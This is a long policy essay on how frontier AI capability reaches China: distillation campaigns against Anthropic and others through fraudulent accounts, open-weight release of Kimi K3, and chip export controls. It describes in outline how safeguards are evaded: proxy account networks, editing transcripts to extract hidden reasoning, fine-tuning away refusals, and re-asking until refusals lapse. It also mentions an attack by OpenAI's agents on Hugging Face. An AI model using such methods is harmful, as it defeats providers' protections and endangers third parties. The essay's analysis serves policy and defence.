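Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Developers train small, cheap models on the outputs of their own large ones, and DeepSeek has published six small models trained on the output of its R1 model. American companies object when outsiders use their closed models to build competing ones, which their terms of service forbid. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so a Chinese lab breaks its rules by signing up.

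Labs get around such bans by using proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' questions with those of unrelated customers.

Companies have not enforced these terms evenly. American academics worried about them in 2022 and 2023, according to Interconnects, but nobody acted against the smaller developers. American firms also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. The technique is the same, but Thinking Machines needed no false accounts because Moonshot gives its models away.

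### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision |
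| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, as one would expect from a lab copying Anthropic's models. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

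Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, when the numbers grew. ThePrint reported that Anthropic disrupted operations by seven Chinese labs in those months and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July. Those exchanges came from some 3,500 accounts, an average of about 43,000 each.

The US government made its fullest accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "core" of how these companies develop AI.

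The agencies infer that last point from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much their models improved. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, though the agencies don't claim that it did.

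In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times' article on the review, reports that researchers and companies used American models to write answers and code for training Chinese ones, that firms built software to automate the work, and that Beijing encouraged distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into factories. The review is better evidence that the practice is widespread, because much of its material comes from the people doing it. But the review mostly concerns small models for particular jobs, so it can't establish how DeepSeek or Moonshot built their best models.

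China rejects the accusations. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* reported that in July the commerce ministry said they lacked factual and legal grounds, called them "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures. The ministry also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*. At private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

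The charges and the denials deserve equal caution, because everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Chinese models undercut Anthropic and OpenAI on price, and Anthropic uses the allegations to argue for the export controls it already supported. The US agencies work for one of the two rival governments, and Beijing is protecting its own companies.

### How much of China's progress does it explain?

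The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months, but this depends on its figure of a sixteenfold American advantage in compute. If the advantage is only fivefold, as the AI Futures Project estimates, compute alone accounts for the observed lag, and distillation has almost no effect on it.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped. Interconnects, whose author worked on the open model Olmo 3, expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. If each exchange by Moonshot and MiniMax ran to 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, those two labs would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to matter in post-training, as one of Olmo 3's training sets for that purpose held 20 billion. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. But many such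 requests only clean up existing data, and a large number of tokens may yield few worth training on. Interconnects concluded in February, before the Alibaba figures came out, that distillation was useful to Chinese labs but not crucial.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. But Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last weeks of training. The agencies say Moonshot also distilled older Claude models. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

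Rawat and colleagues tried to find evidence in the models themselves. Their method takes text from each possible teacher and compares the loss of the suspected student with the loss of an earlier model from the same family:

score = loss of the earlier model − loss of the suspected student

A high score means the newer model has become much better at predicting that teacher's writing. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that had improved in the team's own experiments, and for seven published models whose teacher was already known. For DeepSeek-R1, it ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top.

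Rawat and colleagues call that result preliminary, with good reason. The Alibaba model may itself have learned from o1. The method also never found the right teacher when they used only the teacher's final answers, and OpenAI hides o1's reasoning. They also tried the method on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, without a suitable earlier version of it. The method ranked two Chinese models as the most likely teachers. One team member works at OpenAI, which also supported the research with gifts.

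Even a firmer result wouldn't show how much the student gained. In one experiment, the teacher was identifiable after the student had trained on 32 of its answers, so a model could carry clear traces of a teacher that had contributed almost nothing to its abilities.

The most informative test of how much distillation matters would be to cut off Chinese labs' access to American models' answers, and something like this began in the autumn of 2026. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic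 загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of the same Reuters report. If the sources are right, distillation matters enough to delay a flagship model. But this doesn't show that distillation is the core of the work, and Z.ai still released a smaller new model, GLM-5.4, in November. New American limits on rented chips took effect on 19 November, so a slowdown in 2027 would have at least two possible causes.

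### Making answers harder to copy

Providers can look for accounts that run day and night at full capacity, or for hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same question. They can check customers' identities, share warnings with each other and show summaries instead of a model's full reasoning. The September advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

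Secret countermeasures can give honest customers worse answers without their knowledge. In June, Anthropic apologised for using invisible safeguards in Fable 5 and promised to tell users whenever it passed a request to a weaker model (quoted in Willison, 2026).

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that copiers extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and put its false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. One safeguard stops customers from editing a conversation's record to draw out hidden reasoning, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic explains on its support pages that, for several models, this safeguard covers only accounts opened since 31 August.

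No outsider has confirmed the reduction. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would also fall if copiers got better at hiding. The claim covers reasoning but not ordinary answers, which are less useful for training a student model but still have some value. Tom's Hardware points out that developers can also buy logs of conversations that legitimate customers have already had, and that a provider can hardly tell those customers from any others.

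### What the law can do

Distillation itself is legal, and breaking a company's terms of service is normally a matter between the company and its customer. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are enough to deal with large state-backed campaigns.

The main bill in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. It would order an assessment of foreign attacks on closed American models, create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions against them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 a week after the bill was introduced. Neither chamber has passed it, according to The Lobby News. A second bill, from July, would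 let AI companies share more information about distillation and other threats, according to its sponsors.

The Center for Data Innovation likes H.R. 8283 as a starting point but thinks its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. This is a serious flaw because companies write those terms and can change them, so a private contract could help determine whom the US government punishes.

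The administration has also threatened to act without a new law. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of companies whose access to American technology is restricted. Zhou writes that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer for distillation.

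A listing may achieve little, as Z.ai's case shows. The Commerce Department blacklisted Z.ai in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, which the company disputes, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*. The September advisory alleges that Z.ai had nevertheless distilled billions of tokens from two of the best American models by mid-2026. A listing might hurt Moonshot more, because the company relies heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

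## What changes when a powerful model's weights are published?

Publishing a model's weights irreversibly gives its abilities to everyone, whereas theft and distillation give them to one rival. The most disputed release so far is Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched as an online service on 16 July 2026 and whose weights it published on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). By then, British and American testers had found it better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model.

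### What the developer gives up

A developer can't recall published weights. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could obey because it controlled access to the model. A similar order to Moonshot in August might have closed the official download page, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working.

The developer also can't see what people do with the model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned their accounts. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and no record of the attack.

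Companies that host an open-weight model can still monitor their customers, and Kimi K3 is so large that most people will need a host. It has 2.8 trillion weights at about half a byte each, and Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the file at roughly 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes ten of them. That is too much for a gaming computer, but a criminal group could rent a large enough server.

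Finally, the developer can't enforce its safeguards. Some of a closed model's safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and anyone who downloads a model can leave them out. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The new owner can undo this by training the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

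The safeguards on recent Chinese models take little effort to bypass. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but that testers got past this by asking again a few times.

### Can safeguards survive modification?

Researchers have tried two main ways of making safeguards last. In the first, the developer simulates an attacker's retraining while training the model, and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that its version of this method withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) retested it along with a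 similar method, and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat them.

The second approach is to remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities.

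This is the most encouraging result so far, but it would not stop a state. That much retraining takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), which a single modern chip can do in less than a day. Finding the text and knowing what to do with it is probably harder. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can repair software has most of the abilities it needs to attack it.

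AISI concluded in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, although several in combination could reduce the risk.

### How long the head start lasts

If published weights can't be made safe, the time between a closed model and an open-weight equivalent matters because defenders can use it to prepare. Estimates of this gap differ by test and date.

| Who measured | What | Open-weight lag |
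|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index in April 2026, a score that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

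AISI's estimate comes from two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, which require a long chain of correct steps, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate of six to seven months. This could mean that the lag has grown again since those jumps, but Epoch AI uses different tests, so the table can't confirm it.

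AISI's estimate can be checked against one event. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack. A lag of four to seven months would put the first open-weight model to do so between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 completed the attack in tests published on 23 July, and its weights were released on 27 July, slightly earlier than estimated.

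Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times, so the results do not show that it had caught up. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But an attacker who can't be banned can keep trying. At a true rate of 10 percent, 22 independent attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, early failures might alert someone.

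On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. With the same lag, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027, unless AISI's caveat about jumps applies.

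Some testers already find a smaller gap between open-weight and restricted models. In November, Vals, a testing company, had models try to break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 percent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 percent. In the harder scenario, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

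### How the US government tests Chinese models

A developer's own figures make its model look closer to the frontier than outside tests do. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them non-public, and committed to them before seeing the results.

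| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Expert science (FrontierScience) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, non-public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

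To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits them to the results so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

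CAISI isn't neutral, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. But Britain's AISI also found V4 Pro to be at least five months behind. CAISI's findings don't always go against China, either. In 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on both cost and performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

These comparisons exaggerate the gap for a criminal. CAISI and AISI switch off the American models' safeguards before testing hacking, to measure the most a model can do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 may be much worse at hacking than a closed model and still be more useful to someone the closed model refuses to help.

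### Does publication add to the danger?

Defenders of open release say the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a published model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that most studies of misuse had not made that comparison. It is fair to ask for it, because an AI that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if a library book already explains the same thing.

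The best experiment of this kind is in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

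The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have improved much since the trial, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial also didn't test experts, who might gain more.

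The evidence of added danger is stronger for hacking. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix for its Firefox browser before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Few people have the skill to do this themselves. The attacks were only a demonstration, and defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response to the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, as the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out.

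Every release in a long series could pass a marginal-risk test even as the total risk became very large. Once Kimi K3 is public, for example, publishing another model of the same strength adds almost nothing to the danger, and publishing a slightly stronger one adds only a little.

### Why developers give their models away

Moonshot had a practical reason to publish Kimi K3's weights. Three days after the model's launch, the company stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) explains that publication lets other companies run the model on their own chips, so it can reach many more users than Moonshot could serve. Publication probably suits the Chinese government too, because it spreads Chinese technology abroad and foreign customers don't have to send their data to China.

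Meta's reasons are also commercial. In his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them costs it little, and that it didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. But Meta doesn't publish the weights of all its models. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service.

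Researchers have a better claim to be arguing for the public good. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights. With a downloaded model, a hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a scientist can repeat an experiment years later even if the developer has since changed or withdrawn the model.

### What Washington considered

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how Kimi K3 split Washington into two camps. One wanted to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure. The other, led by software engineers who rely on those models, warned that this would do harm. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter against sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. Digital Trends reports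 that the number of supporters doubled within a day, and that they included OpenAI and Google but not Amazon or Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to a closed one, so neither company's position is surprising. OpenAI's support is harder to explain, because its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had just called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape".

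A ban on using Chinese models in the United States could keep them out of power stations and government offices, where a hidden flaw might do damage, but it would not stop a hacker in another country from using Kimi K3 against an American company. Fedasiuk proposes sanctions on labs that commit large-scale fraud to copy American models. These sanctions would not restrict open release itself. By mid-October the US government had not imposed a general ban. Zhou describes a combination of limits on government purchases, technical defences against copying, and support for American open-weight models.

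Others want developers in every country to delay or limit the release of dangerous abilities. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends testing for and controlling specific high-risk abilities instead of whole models. Another approach is staged release, which gives defenders a model first. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American companies this way. Mediafax reproduces a post about a paper that compares 13 of those companies with 267 Chinese technology firms. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more software flaws than expected, or 36 extra per company each month. The increase was only about 40 percent when they were compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic also chose the participants, which may have affected the results.

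Even if the smaller figure is right, a head start seems useful. But an American developer that stages its release can't decide how long the head start lasts, because that depends on when somebody else publishes a model of similar strength. The most likely to do so are Chinese companies, which American release rules don't bind.

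## Do controls on chips and rented computing slow the spread?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the chips it needs to train new models, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A rough calculation suggests that the controls put China about two months further behind than it would otherwise be, and that the new rule could add one or two more. Governments can't recall a model's weights once they are published, and chip controls do far less to limit who can use them.

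### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which must be manufactured, shipped and installed in a building with a large power supply. Proposals for checking AI agreements often start with hardware because inspectors can count the chips. A model's weights are harder to track because they are a file, and copying it leaves the original in place.

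Few companies can make the best chips, and nearly all of them rely on American designs, software or equipment at some stage. This gives Washington power over foreign factories. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can control a foreign-made product because its makers used American technology, even if the product never enters the country.

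The controls apply to Chinese companies in general, not just to military suppliers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes the best commercial AI available to the armed forces, so a control aimed only at the military would be easy to evade.

### From the first controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has changed the rules almost every year.

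- **October 2022:** BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that in such technologies "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible", as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production Of Advanced Computing*.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightened the limits so that buyers couldn't get round them by combining many smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).
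- **December 2024:** BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and more chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and for some model weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
- **April to July 2025:** BIS told Nvidia by private letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip, then reversed the decision three months later. BIS published neither document, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.
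- **December 2025 and January 2026:** President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200, in return for what Covington (2026) describes as a 25 percent payment to the United States. BIS now considers each application separately. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive.

The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's aim. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that the sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it build better frontier models. Trump sees no conflict, because the controls still cover the best chips. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said in November, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote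 access to AI chips*.

### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) and the National Law Review (2026) describe its main parts:

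- **Who needs a licence.** Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs one if they know the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
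- **Chips already installed.** A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- **Knowing the customer.** Chip sellers must find out who rents from the data centres they supply, and who owns those customers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use.
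- **Five more countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

BIS will consider applications case by case, so this isn't a ban. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS has not explained how it will decide them. If it is lenient, most of the trade could continue.

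The rule also has loopholes. It doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, because chips that stay there haven't been exported. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which helps online shops and social media companies. A Chinese company could also rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. Joining them for one training run would create the kind of link that the rule covers, but the company could use them separately, for instance to answer customers' requests.

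The rule might not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to license a computing service, partly because BIS had supported a bill to give it that power. The House passed this bill, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law. BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. This surprised lawyers, because BIS had let companies build an industry on the opposite assumption.

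### What 12 million units can train

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed in a way that allows for the precision of its calculations. For an AI chip,

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bits per number

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. That is over three times 4,800, the TPP at which a single chip came under the main control of October 2023. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100.

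Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758 chips, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 percent of their top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the chips could then perform

758 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The table shows how long the same chips would need to match three known models, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

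| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years 3 months |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

With 8-bit numbers, the chips could run up to twice as fast, cutting these times by up to half. The figures leave out the experiments a lab runs before the main training, which can also take a lot of compute.

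WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", and it is low for a cloud business. The unenforced Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much computing each year without a licence. But a patient Chinese lab could stay under the threshold and still train a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, which was close to the frontier when it came out. The threshold therefore restricts the largest training runs much more than the spread of capable models.

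### Does any control on weights remain?

The November rule also abolished the only general American control on exporting weights. The AI Diffusion Rule had placed the weights of some closed models in a new export category, 4E091. The category covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country, and BIS would normally have refused licences for countries outside a short list of allies. The control also covered weights trained abroad on American chips.

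The BIS control on model weights never applied to published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model, because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download an equivalent. Each larger open-weight release would therefore have reduced the range of closed models the control covered. In January 2025, BIS believed that no existing model met the control's criteria, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that Grok 4, released six months later, was trained with five times the threshold amount of compute.

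BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but left it in the regulations, so officials could have revived it without writing a new rule. The November rule removed that option. Morrison Foerster and the National Law Review (2026) report that it deletes category 4E091, and the National Law Review adds that the related foreign direct product rule was also removed.

Some narrower controls can still affect model weights. Before selling an H200 to a Chinese company that offers AI as a service, an exporter must verify that the customer has promised not to transfer model weights without disclosing the transfer, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The November rule also requires a licence when someone uses rented computing above the threshold to train or supply models for Chinese companies, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing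 Power* (2026) explains. A Chinese lab therefore can't avoid the rule by paying a company in Singapore to do the training.

BIS can also act by private letter. In June 2026 it required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5, although no published rule mentioned either model. That order covered access to a service, but BIS could presumably try to restrict a file of weights in the same way.

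The loss of 4E091 probably makes little difference to the spread of models. Its licence requirement could stop a company from moving its weights to a foreign data centre, but it couldn't stop theft, and it exempted the Chinese labs that publish their weights.

### How much computing China gets anyway

Most of the evidence on smuggling comes from individual cases and anonymous sources. The largest recent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its AI chips* (2026). At an illustrative price of $40,000 per chip, that is about 120,000 chips, or nearly 160 times the threshold in the new rule.

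American officials suspect that Megaspeed passed some of these chips to China, which the company denies. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports a criminal investigation in the United States and inquiries in Singapore and Malaysia. The $4.8 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed bought, so it is only an upper limit on what the company could have diverted. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies, which most lawyers thought was legal at the time.

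Another gap concerned Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026, after a year of uncertainty, BIS said it would enforce licence requirements for them. One anonymous industry source told GMA News that exporters had sent them hundreds of thousands of chips during that year. This is weak evidence, but if the figure is even roughly right, the gap mattered more than most smuggling cases.

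The Institute for Progress gives the only overall estimate of rented computing. It expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow into China. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

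Chinese companies' actions may be more reliable evidence than other people's claims about them. Reuters reported on 12 November that they were hurrying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before the rule arrived. They probably would not have done so if Chinese chips were an adequate substitute. DeepSeek, however, plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, the software that runs programs on Nvidia chips.

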